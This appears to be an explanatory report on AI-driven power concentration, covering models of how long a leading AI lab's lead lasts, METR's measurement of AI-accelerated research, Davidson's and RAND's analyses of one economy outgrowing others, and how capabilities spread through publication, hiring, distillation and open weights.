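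| Year | Leader's ideas | Follower's, all ideas hoarded | Lead | Follower's, 90% of new ideas public | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 100 ideas, 12 months | 100 | 100 ideas, 12 months |
| 1 | 400 | 200 | 200 ideas, 12 months | 290 | 110 ideas, 5.6 months |
| 3 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 ideas, 12 months | 1,467 | 133 ideas, 1.5 months |
| 5 | 6,400 | 3,200 | 3,200 ideas, 12 months | 6,239 | 161 ideas, 13 days |

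When most ideas are public, the leader's stock of secret ideas grows by 61 percent in five years, but its lead in time nearly disappears. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century.

Another commenter asked whether the lead in ideas might be the one that wins wars. Kokotajlo thought it might be, and admitted that his model handled this badly. But in the last row, 161 extra ideas make the leader's stock less than 3 percent larger than the follower's, down from twice as large at the start. The extra ideas would be decisive only if a few of them were enormously valuable on their own, which is the case Yudkowsky described as a cliff.

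### Christiano's objection and the 30 percent reply

Christiano expects the runners-up to stay close to the leader. In the paraphrase given in Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, their AI would be almost as capable as the leader's, so they could resist the leader's AI, and they would soon reach its current level, even if the leader had moved ahead by then. The wiki's author suspects that even Christiano would expect one dominant power if such a system appeared in a world where nobody else had anything similar. If so, the disagreement is mostly about what AI the rivals will have when the leader builds such a system.

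Christiano also doubted that a project could stay ahead by keeping its technology to itself. In comments on Kokotajlo's post, he argued that AI progress depends more on computing power, energy and data than on a few people's insights, and that a project must trade to get these inputs. A project that sold its technology would earn money to buy more of them, so a secretive project would fall behind. Kokotajlo replied that investors can support a secretive project for several years, and that a government could fund one from taxes for longer. A third participant pointed out that companies can sell the use of an invention without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. AI companies now do the same, which weakens Christiano's argument about trade but not his argument about computing power.

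Christiano accepted that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. The disagreement was over companies, which start much smaller. A project that spends a billion dollars a year would have to double about 17 times to match the world economy.

In the retraction, Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the relevant research at the start of a multi-year acceleration would probably gain a decisive advantage. The model gives this view limited support. If the leader finds 30 percent of its new ideas in-house and the other 70 percent are public, a 12-month lead falls to about 4 months after two years and 1 month after five. The lead shrinks more slowly than in the 10 percent case, but the leader would still have to act early. The lead lasts longer if the rivals keep their ideas secret too, because the follower then gains less from others' work.

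### How much AI research AI now does

METR measured the feedback at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

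People still led the research, with AI as an assistant. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). If they were even roughly right, most of the gain in individual productivity did not carry over to the finished model, as would happen if experiments or decisions were the bottleneck.

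Other causes could account for part of the acceleration. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities had already begun improving faster around the time companies introduced reasoning models in 2024. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of Anthropic's speed-up to higher spending and other inputs.

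AI systems can now do long tasks on their own if someone can check the answer. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure tasks by how long they take a skilled human, and estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In METR's original data this length doubled every four months. The update adds much longer tasks and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models are weaker at work that requires judgment. Newsroom America also reports that when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

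Ordinary research is also messier than a benchmark. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35 percent of those that involved launching one. Naam calculates that the agents could reach 80 percent success only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes. They are a long way from replacing the researchers, although they are improving quickly.

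Two experiments tested whether AI could do a whole research project. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments.

In July 2026 Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, six days and a $3,000 budget. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* gives their scores as 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but their complaints about design and unsupported conclusions were specific. The team's article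 in AI as Normal Technology, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, reports that the agents dropped promising ideas after testing them on poor data, kept pursuing unpromising directions and spent less than half their budget.

These failures make it harder for a leading laboratory to widen its lead, because it cannot yet rely on its AI to produce a stream of major secret ideas, but they also make it harder for followers to catch up, because they cannot use AI to rediscover the leader's secrets. The ideas a laboratory keeps secret should therefore stay exclusive for longer. Once models can reliably reinvent unpublished techniques, secrecy will protect a lead much less, even though overall progress will be faster.

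Help with routine work is easier for rivals to match. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which the researchers could rent. An assistant that everyone can buy speeds up both the leader and its rivals, as public ideas do in Kokotajlo's model. Heavy use is expensive, though. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, and one in ten used at least $23,000 worth. That cost favours rich laboratories over poor ones, but gives the richest little advantage over each other.

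### Are the leading laboratories moving apart?

Anthropic's doubled pace could shrink or grow its lead, depending on whether its rivals also speed up. If it was six months ahead of a rival at the old pace and both companies now move twice as fast, the rival needs only three months to reach the point where Anthropic is now. If only Anthropic speeds up, it makes two years of progress at the old pace in one year while the rival makes one, so its lead grows to 18 months. METR took its measurements inside one company, so they fit either case.

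Comparisons with other companies suggest that part of Anthropic's gain was catching up. Naam says that much of its acceleration came while it was behind the frontier. Lorica reports that METR's estimate falls from about 2 to 1.4 when it includes other laboratories' models. A follower that speeds up until it reaches the leader is evidence against runaway leads. To show a runaway lead, Anthropic would have to keep pulling ahead after it reached the front.

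So far, the best public models from rival companies remain close in capability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Public models are an imperfect guide to the size of a lead, because Anthropic has not released the systems that speed up its research. It also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this as commercially necessary and as a way to avoid giving rivals a roadmap, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. A leading laboratory is now deliberately withholding ideas about how to speed up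 research, so the size of its lead depends on how much its rivals have discovered and are also keeping secret.

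## Whether one economy could outgrow all the others

Once rivals catch up in AI software, the leader keeps an advantage only if it has already used its lead to gain something more durable, such as factories, power stations and robots. If these helped it build still more of them, faster than anyone else could, the leader might end up producing nearly all of the world's output without attacking anybody.

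### Why a bigger economy might grow faster

Tom Davidson, who also worked on the estimates of r in the previous section, examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). National economies have lately grown at roughly steady rates. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their outputs stays constant. American output is now about eight times British output, and at equal growth rates it would still be about eight times as large in a century.

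Davidson expects growth to accelerate once AI and robots can do all the work people do. At present, a rich country can buy more machines but not more people to run them, so each extra machine adds less output than the one before. With AGI, it could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more robots.

In an earlier report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), he argued that a similar loop drove growth for most of history. Better ideas let the world feed more people, who then came up with more ideas. Annual world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, but only a few hundred more to reach 3 percent. The loop ended around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. Most researchers of very long-run growth instead emphasise a single jump around the Industrial Revolution, which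 gives less reason to expect another acceleration.

The simplest equation for this kind of growth is

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t),

where Y0 is an economy's output at the start, Y(t) is its output after t years and k measures the strength of the feedback. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose two economies start with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 1/6000.

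| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate (percent a year) | Follower's output | Leader's share (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 50 | 120 | 2 | 60 | 67 |
| 90 | 600 | 10 | 100 | 86 |
| 99 | 6,000 | 100 | 118 | 98 |

The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 100, so it can only describe growth before some physical limit takes over. As in the previous section, the follower stays a fixed time behind, here 50 years, but the leader's output rises from 1.5 times the follower's at the start to 51 times by year 99.

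Size alone decides the winner only if k is the same for both economies. If the follower invests more of its output and its k is therefore 1.5 times the leader's, the split stays at 60:40. If its k is twice the leader's, it overtakes the leader in year 50.

Some historical evidence suggests that larger populations develop technology faster. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) compared societies that had no technological contact with one another. Collins, in *More people, more ideas*, lists the five regions as the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. Two unrelated rankings of five would match by chance only one time in 120, but Eurasia may also have had better plants and animals to domesticate. And because these regions could not copy one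 another, the comparison shows what happens when technology does not spread.

### Trade, suppliers, copying and betrayal

One of four objections Davidson considers is that countries trade, so the size of the trading bloc, rather than of the country, determines how fast it grows. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If the other 75 percent traded freely among themselves and excluded it, then with k = 1/6000 and a world output of 100, the American share would fall below 5 percent by year 72. If the others were instead three economies of 25 that refused to trade with each other, none of the four would pull ahead.

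A country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could get the United States there. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise relative to everyone else would take the United States to about 72 percent, or China to about 67 percent. The comparison is weak because Britain started from 1 percent and reached only 8. The United States could also reach a majority by joining with its allies. The allies Davidson counts (the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia) bring the total to 50.5 percent, so the bloc would lose its majority if even Australia left.

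Another objection is that no country can make everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the United States would have to reinvent them if trade stopped. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of the remaining output, and if output were doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover the loss. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of ending trade to negotiate deals that preserved its lead.

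This reply depends on the damage being roughly equal. If the leader in the table falls from 60 to 20 and the follower falls from 40 to 13, the leader is still ahead, though growth is a third as fast. But if the follower makes the critical machines that the leader lacks, and so falls only to 27, it becomes the larger economy and starts to pull away.

Davidson takes most seriously the objection that followers can copy discoveries the leader has to make itself, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. He notes that OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. A follower can also train its AI on the answers of a model it rents, or take apart a robot it has bought.

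The leader's own companies would spread the technology too. AI can supply thinking, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI companies would profit from helping, say, German firms build robots in German factories. Each sale would make both firms richer, but the rest of the world would also learn from it how to make the product. A government that wanted to raise its country's share of world output would have to ban many sales that raise the country's income.

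Copying helps followers less if it is slow compared with the leader's progress. Suppose the leader's AI makes technology advance 100 times faster than today, while engineers elsewhere still take a year to understand a new machine. By the time they can build it, the leader will have made a century of progress at today's pace. If those engineers have AI almost as good as the leader's, they can copy faster too. So the strength of this objection depends on how far behind the followers' AI is and on whether they can rent the leader's.

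The last objection is that outgrowing the world sets a dangerous precedent. If 100 people have equal wealth, 51 of them can form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the other 25, and so on. After seven rounds, only two people are left. People who foresee this might refuse to start. Davidson replies that members of a bloc might take the risk anyway, or use AI to make binding promises. He finds two other replies more convincing. A shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and a government can stop part of its country from breaking away.

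Davidson concludes that a country or bloc could outgrow the rest if it has more than half of world output, accepts some short-term losses, coordinates well internally and works hard to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies is the most likely to try, by expanding current limits on chip exports to authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in the leading country might also do it. He is unsure whether copying would keep the leader below 90 percent of world output.

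If he is right, the winner could differ if history were rerun. An economy with 40 percent of world output could dominate if it found partners, but fade if the others partnered with each other first.

### Would growth be fast enough?

Most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) explains why with "weak links", tasks that production cannot do without. Suppose an economy's output is the harmonic mean of ten tasks, each at level 1. If machines make nine of them infinitely productive, output rises from 1 to 10 and stays there until the tenth task improves. Moving the displaced workers to the tenth task would raise this limit but not remove it.

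Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If AI automates tasks the way earlier machines did, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, income becomes infinite around 2060. Weak links therefore delay explosive growth without ruling it out, and the outcome depends on how soon machines can do the last tasks. Their evidence about the past has an obvious weakness, since they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks firms had automated in each year, a measurement they themselves call "heroic".

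Several tasks could be the last weak link. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the last weak link will be checking the results. If AI did 99 percent of the work and people had to verify it, verification would limit growth.

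Other economists have estimated AI's effect on productivity over ten years. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites Daron Acemoglu's upper limit of a 0.66 percent gain over the whole decade, which he lowers to 0.53 percent because AI struggles to learn tasks with no clear measure of success. According to Jones and Tonetti, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much. Both estimates predate the AI agents now at work in the leading laboratories.

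The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. They gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all industrial work faster than people. Even then, their median forecast for growth was 3.5 percent a year, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent for 2050. They pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, that power plants take years to build, and that no developed economy has ever sustained growth above 10 percent.

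The lack of a precedent is weaker evidence than it seems, because no country has ever been able to manufacture workers. The argument about delays is stronger, at least for the next decade. But *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a newer model in which growth can be explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come sooner. It predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario.

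How far a leader could pull ahead depends heavily on who is right in these disagreements. Davidson gives the example of a leader whose economy is 50 percent larger than a rival's, which puts it about 14 years ahead at 3 percent growth. The table shows how much larger the leader's economy would be if both economies follow the same path, 14 years apart, and growth settles at a faster rate.

| Growth rate | Leader's output as a multiple of the follower's | Leader's share of the two (percent) |
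|---|---|---|
| 3 percent (today, in Davidson's example) | 1.5 | 60 |
| 3.5 percent (economists' median for rapid AI progress) | 1.6 | 62 |
| 13 percent (Jones's fastest scenario for 2040) | 5.5 | 85 |
| 30 percent (Bayesian Investor) | 39 | 98 |
| Doubling every two years (Davidson) | 128 | 99 |

If the surveyed economists are right, the leader gains almost nothing from acceleration. At 13 percent growth, the leader would dominate, but the follower would keep a substantial share.

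GDP may be a poor measure of the growth that matters for power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that the physical output of factories could grow enormously while GDP grows much less, because sectors that improve slowly come to make up a larger share of GDP. A country whose robots doubled its stock of weapons and power plants every year could become dominant even if slow progress in hospitals and schools kept its GDP growth modest.

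### Claiming resources in space

Economic growth must eventually slow as technology approaches its limits, and then the followers catch up. Suppose neither economy in the first table can produce more than 6,000. The leader reaches that limit in year 99, when it has 98 percent of total output. The follower reaches it in year 149, and the split becomes 50:50. The leader would then have outgrown the world and dominated for a few decades before the two economies became equal again.

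Davidson argues that the leader could avoid this by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so an economy that captured all the Sun's energy, and had enough raw materials, might produce a billion times as much. If the leader claimed 98 percent of that energy in year 99, the follower could later match the leader's technology but not its output. Davidson thinks the owner of the solar system's resources could plausibly go on to control everything beyond it.

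This works even if each country claims space resources only in proportion to its output. A temporary lead in technology turns into a permanent lead in resources, but the claims do not make the distribution more unequal. They would do that only if space were winner-take-all, for example if a country with 60 percent of world output could seize more than 90 percent of the solar system. Davidson considers this plausible but leaves it open. Other countries would have strong reasons to resist, although the leader might reassure them by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty on Earth.

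If large-scale industry in space becomes possible only after the followers have caught up, they can claim equal shares. To claim more than they do, the leader needs rockets and space factories while its lead on Earth is still large.

### Could one company do it?

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow everyone else. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might be the first to automate AI research, then use its lead to attract investors and buy most of the world's AI chips, lobby for favourable rules, or sabotage its rivals. With a monopoly, it would control nearly all of the world's thinking, adjusted for quality, because AI would do far more thinking than people.

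The leading AI company would still need more physical capital than the rest of the world combined. Davidson puts the existing stock at about $400 trillion, far too much to buy. But suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of factories and robots that can build copies of themselves, nine months before a rival catches up in AI. If this capital doubles every month, it will reach $512 trillion by then.

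The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If doubling takes two months, the company must start with about $18 trillion. If it takes a year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, $1 trillion grows to only $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later added that the calculation should start at the end of the software intelligence explosion, when the company's AI would be much better at designing robots, and that this makes the scenario more plausible.

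A company's managers can refuse any trade that would help its rivals catch up, which gives it one advantage over a country. But the company would depend on governments and suppliers it doesn't control. A state has strong security reasons to stop a company from acquiring that much industry. A supplier with a near-monopoly, such as ASML, could demand a large share of the profits, or wait a few months and deal with the runner-up instead. Davidson thinks one company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably won't.

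### RAND's model of two blocs

Davidson works out the gap between economies from how each one grows. In RAND's model of decisive economic advantage, Tobias Sytsma instead describes the gaps directly and asks whether they close or widen by themselves.

The model compares a leading and a following bloc, and assumes that AI can replace human workers completely. It tracks three gaps, in technology quality (Δx), in the use of AI across the economy (Δz) and in hardware such as chips and data centres (Δh). Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. It is 0 when the blocs are equal and about 0.69 when the leader has twice as much. The gaps change each year according to these equations:

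change in Δx = φ + λ_x Δx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

change in Δz = ξ + ρ Δx + λ_z Δz − τ × (Δz − Δh, if that is positive)

change in Δh = ψ + μ Δy + λ_h Δh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks when nothing else affects it. A negative λ means the gap closes as followers copy the leader, while a positive λ_x means better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can. If λ_x is −0.14, for example, half the technology gap disappears in five years.

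The other terms describe how the gaps affect one another. A bloc that uses more AI improves its technology by learning from experience, with strength β (unrelated to the β of the urn models). Better technology encourages wider use, with strength ρ. A shortage of hardware limits use, with strength τ. The income gap, Δy, adds to the hardware gap with strength μ, because richer blocs can buy more chips. If investors respond quickly and hardware is plentiful, Δy is just Δx + Δz.

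With plentiful hardware, only the first two gaps matter for whether the leader pulls away. They close after the head start ends if two conditions hold:

λ_x + λ_z < 0 and λ_x λ_z > βρ.

The first condition means that, on balance, the gaps shrink when left alone. The second compares the forces that close the gaps with the loop in which use improves technology and better technology increases use. Suppose λ_x and λ_z are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, and the gaps close. If β and ρ are both 0.9, βρ is 0.81 and the gaps widen, even though followers copy as fast as before.

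The table follows a leader whose technology and use of AI are both about 10 percent ahead at the start (gaps of 0.1).

| β and ρ | Leader's technology as a multiple of the follower's after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 1.31 |
| 0.9 | 27 | A number with 48 digits |

The last entry is impossible. The model can show whether a gap starts to widen, but its predictions become meaningless once the gap is very large.

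If hardware is scarce, the leader can use only as much AI as its chips allow. This slows it down, but it can also protect its lead, because the leader earns more and can buy more chips. The gaps then widen if

βμ > λ_x (λ_h + μ).

If λ_x = λ_h = −0.2 and β = 0.9, the lead grows when μ is above about 0.036. On RAND's scale, that corresponds to investing an extra 3.6 percent of GDP a year in AI infrastructure. In the simulations, μ ranges from 0.003, roughly the level of global cloud spending in 2025, to 0.1, comparable to wartime mobilisation.

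### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen parameters. The gaps eventually closed in about 20 percent of runs. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 percent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how fast investors responded. If the two began with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for 20 years to open a gap that large.

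The remaining runs also count as divergence, but after 20 years the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich. By Davidson's figures, the United States already produces about 1.25 times as much as China, which means many of these runs hardly look like dominance. The gaps could still become extreme later if nothing in the model changed.

A longer head start did little to change how often the gaps closed, because the equations' stability conditions do not include the head start. But it does determine the size of the initial gaps, and so how far they can widen in 20 years. Lengthening it from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs that reached a 100-fold gap from 46 to 62 percent when investors responded quickly, and from 39 to 58 percent when they responded slowly.

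About 96 percent of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap had self-reinforcing technology (a positive λ_x), and these took about ten years on average to reach it. Another 80 runs reached it more slowly by reinvesting income in hardware. Only two reached it purely through the loop between use and technology, because a leader that expands its use of AI that quickly usually runs short of hardware.

RAND also tested what happens if the follower waits to act until the leader is five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to turn income into hardware. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower uses standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each policy prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20.

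| What drives the gap | Policy | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing technology | Denial | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Self-reinforcing technology | Containment | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Other feedback | Denial | 30 | 68 | 93 |
| Other feedback | Containment | 10 | 15 | 19 |

Late action fails against self-reinforcing technology because the policies are too weak to make λ_x negative in most of these runs. Strong denial delays the 100-fold gap by only 1.3 years on average, compared with 6.9 years when other feedback causes the gap. Acting earlier helps, but strong denial still prevents the gap in only about a quarter of the runs with self-reinforcing technology.

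The 93 percent figure is less encouraging than it looks because it comes from only about 80 runs of a model that assumes the policy works. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income might not be able to cut off the leader's chip supply, especially if the leader or its allies make the chips.

### How much the model can tell us

Most of the divergence follows from the range Sytsma chose for λ_x, so the percentages are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λ_x at random from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely, so 62.5 percent of the draws have a positive λ_x, meaning that technology is self-reinforcing. All of those runs diverge because λ_z is always negative, so λ_x λ_z is negative too and can't exceed βρ.

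The simulations reached a 100-fold gap 51 percent of the time, but someone who puts the chance of self-reinforcing technology (a positive λ_x) at 20 percent, and otherwise accepts the ranges, should expect such a gap only about 20 percent of the time. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λ_x, and 1,942 of these, or about 78 percent, reached a 100-fold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 did, or about 5 percent.

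The ranges for β and ρ, both 0 to 1, are even harder to defend because there is no historical evidence about either. At the midpoints of these ranges, βρ is 0.25, while the midpoints of the negative range for λ_x and the range for λ_z give a product of about 0.03. In a typical draw, the feedback loop is therefore several times stronger than the forces opposing it, and scarce hardware is often the only thing that prevents divergence.

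The model also keeps all these strengths constant for 20 years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that feedback in AI research may weaken as researchers run short of human labour, computing power or data. Catching up may also get easier as the gap grows, because there is more to copy. RAND notes that the gap would then become very large but stay finite, instead of widening endlessly.

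The eventual size of the income gap depends on how strongly copying helps the follower catch up. Suppose the gap g, measured as the natural log of the ratio of the two incomes, would otherwise grow by 0.1g a year, and copying removes 0.05g² a year. The gap settles at 2, which makes the leader about seven times as rich and leaves the follower with 12 percent of their combined income. If copying removes only 0.02g², the gap settles at 5, and the follower has less than 1 percent. Both cases begin with the same widening gap, but the first arguably ends in a lasting, though very unequal, mixture, and the second ends in dominance.

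The model also leaves out alliances and the effects of trade between the blocs. In Davidson's trade objection, a follower finds partners and becomes the larger side, but this cannot happen with only two blocs. Leaving out alliances probably makes dominance look more likely than it is, unless the leader is better at attracting allies.

The upper limit of 0.50 for λ_x matters more than any of these omissions. Sytsma starts from the estimate that AI software improves by a factor of four a year, or 1.4 in natural logarithms, and assumes that automated research would make this four times as fast, adding three times the original rate. He also assumes that only the leader automates its research, that half of software progress matters for overall technology, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the extra speed despite the follower's copying. Multiplying 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 gives about 0.53, which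 he rounds down.

This calculation gives the amount by which the gap grows each year, but λ_x multiplies the existing gap. The two agree only when the gap equals 1, meaning that the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The model makes the leader pull away faster than the calculation supports when the gap is larger than 1, and more slowly when it is smaller.

The assumption that a quarter of the extra speed remains after copying is also a guess. If only a tenth remained, the same calculation would give an upper limit of 0.21, and 41 percent of the draws would be positive instead of 62.5 percent. The limit could be even lower if the follower automated its own research soon afterwards.

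## How AI capabilities spread from leaders to followers

How long a lead in AI lasts depends heavily on how much followers can copy from the leader. In Kokotajlo's revised model, the leader's head start nearly vanishes when most ideas are public, and RAND had to guess how much of a leader's extra speed would remain after others imitated it. Followers can read published research, hire the leader's staff or work out the same ideas themselves. They can also buy access to the leader's models, train their own on the outputs, download released models or steal unreleased ones. A leader can close some of these channels with little harm to itself, but closing others would slow its own growth.

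### Ideas and the people who have them

For years AI companies published research that their competitors could use. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, give several reasons. Publishing attracted talented researchers, the techniques worked best with data and infrastructure that only the companies had, and the technology giants mostly operated in neighbouring markets. The leading laboratories now sell competing chatbots and coding agents, so the last reason no longer applies. A leader that stops publishing becomes less attractive to recruits, but it can still use the research that others publish.

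A company that keeps its methods secret still shows rivals what is possible when it releases a product. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less computing power. To keep rivals from learning what is possible, a leader would have to hide the product too, and so give up selling it.

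Epoch AI doubts that imitation can make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power. Even a company that understood an innovation at once would need perhaps three months to train a new model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend far more on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that copying has not saved them the work of finding out what succeeds. The leader's researchers also get ideas from the followers' papers.

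Researchers who change jobs take with them knowledge that rarely appears in papers, such as which approaches failed. A rich laboratory can pay people to stay. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower prices. But pay does not keep people who want to run their own company, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. California, where both companies have their headquarters, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. A leading laboratory could instead let each researcher see only part of the work, though this would slow its own research.

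Rivals can discover the same ideas independently, even if the leader keeps its work secret. A shortage of chips can help them, because it pushes companies to look for savings and because a risky experiment costs less when the training run is small. DeepSeek developed several efficient techniques this way. But testing ideas takes computing power, and many of the most important advances, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from companies that had plenty of it. A leader can slow independent discovery only by keeping chips from its rivals, which requires a government's help.

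### Outputs, access and weights

A follower can also send a finished model many questions and train its own model on the answers, which people in the industry loosely call distillation. The Jamestown Foundation notes that companies use it widely for legitimate purposes, but a competitor that does it without permission breaks the seller's terms of service. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models.

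Distillation works best when the student model is not much smaller than the teacher. DeepSeek's R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition. Among models trained on R1's outputs, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. The student's developers also need to do their own reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make up for having several times less computing power, but not ten times less.

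Distillation may halve the American lead over China in AI. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated that a roughly sixteenfold advantage in training compute would give the United States a 13-month lead without distillation, compared with an actual lead of about 6.5 months (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). Published research and hiring could explain part of the difference.

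A leader can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts, checking identities or reserving its best model for a few trusted customers. Stricter measures lose more sales. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its spending on computing power was on track to reach about $6 billion a quarter. If Anthropic stopped selling access to its models, it would have to get the money for computing power from investors or a government.

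Anthropic argues that if the US and its allies stopped distillation and the evasion of chip export controls, they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would profit from both measures, so it has a reason to exaggerate, but the institute's figure of 13 months falls within that range.

Selling access to AI spreads its use without spreading the ability to build it, and the seller can withdraw that access. Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that AI companies could cut weaker states off from their models in a dispute over tax or regulation.

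A company that releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, cannot take them back. A leader can keep its own weights private, but it cannot stop a follower from releasing a model that is nearly as good. IDC (2026) describes reports that OpenAI and Anthropic asked the US government to restrict open releases linked to unauthorised distillation. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies signed a letter defending open models. A ban would take cheap models away from American businesses and would not bind anyone abroad.

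Many people can download a model but lack the hardware to run it. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. But Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips for serving the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla counted includes the full recipe for the training data, so other developers can adapt these models more easily than they can rebuild them.

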